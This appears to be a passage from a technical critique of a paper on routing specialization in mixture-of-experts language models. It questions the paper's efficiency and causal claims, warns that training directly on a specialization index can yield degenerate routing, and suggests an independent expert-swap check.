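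The efficiency claim is also doubtful. The paper says the experiment used 15 percent of the original training resources, a figure based on 30 billion tokens of original pre-training. For comparison, *Demons in the Detail* trained a model with only 3.4 billion parameters on at least 120 billion tokens.

With the right controls, the experiment could show that concentrating the routing improves this model's performance, but not that specialization is necessary for that improvement. If the version trained with the ordinary loss also reached 94 percent, the model wouldn't need the extra specialization to perform that well.

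### When an index becomes a training target

Wang and colleagues propose going further and adding routing specialization to the loss during pre-training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} - \lambda_2 S_{spec}$$

Preliminary results reportedly suggest that this increases measured specialization while maintaining performance. If so, that counts against the idea that more specialization improves performance.

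Optimizing a specialization index can also produce a bad model that leaves most of its experts unused. A layer that uses 8 of 128 experts per token reaches the index's maximum of 2.77 when every token goes to the same eight. The balancing term is meant to prevent this, but it conflicts with the specialization term if both are computed on the same mixed batch. They are compatible if the specialization term is computed on each domain separately and the balancing term on the whole mixture, because the router can then satisfy both by giving each domain its own experts.

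The paper also plans a reinforcement learning reward that increases with n-gram expertise and decreases with the stiffness score. A router that ignored the text and always chose the same experts would have an n-gram expertise of 100 percent. The stiffness term would add only random noise, so it would not discourage this.

Even a sensible division of domains might be superficial, for example if the router separated multiple-choice questions from essays. Training a language model to route more modularly could leave its experts with nearly the same skills, as happened with the two halves of Béna and Goodman's networks.

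Leavitt and Morcos guarded against this kind of problem by measuring selectivity with a second index that wasn't part of the loss, and by looking for hidden selectivity and silent units. A developer who trains for routing specialization could run a similar check by sending legal text through the medical experts before and after the training. If the routing index has risen but the swap reduces accuracy no more than it did before, the training has changed the routing without making the experts more specialized in law.
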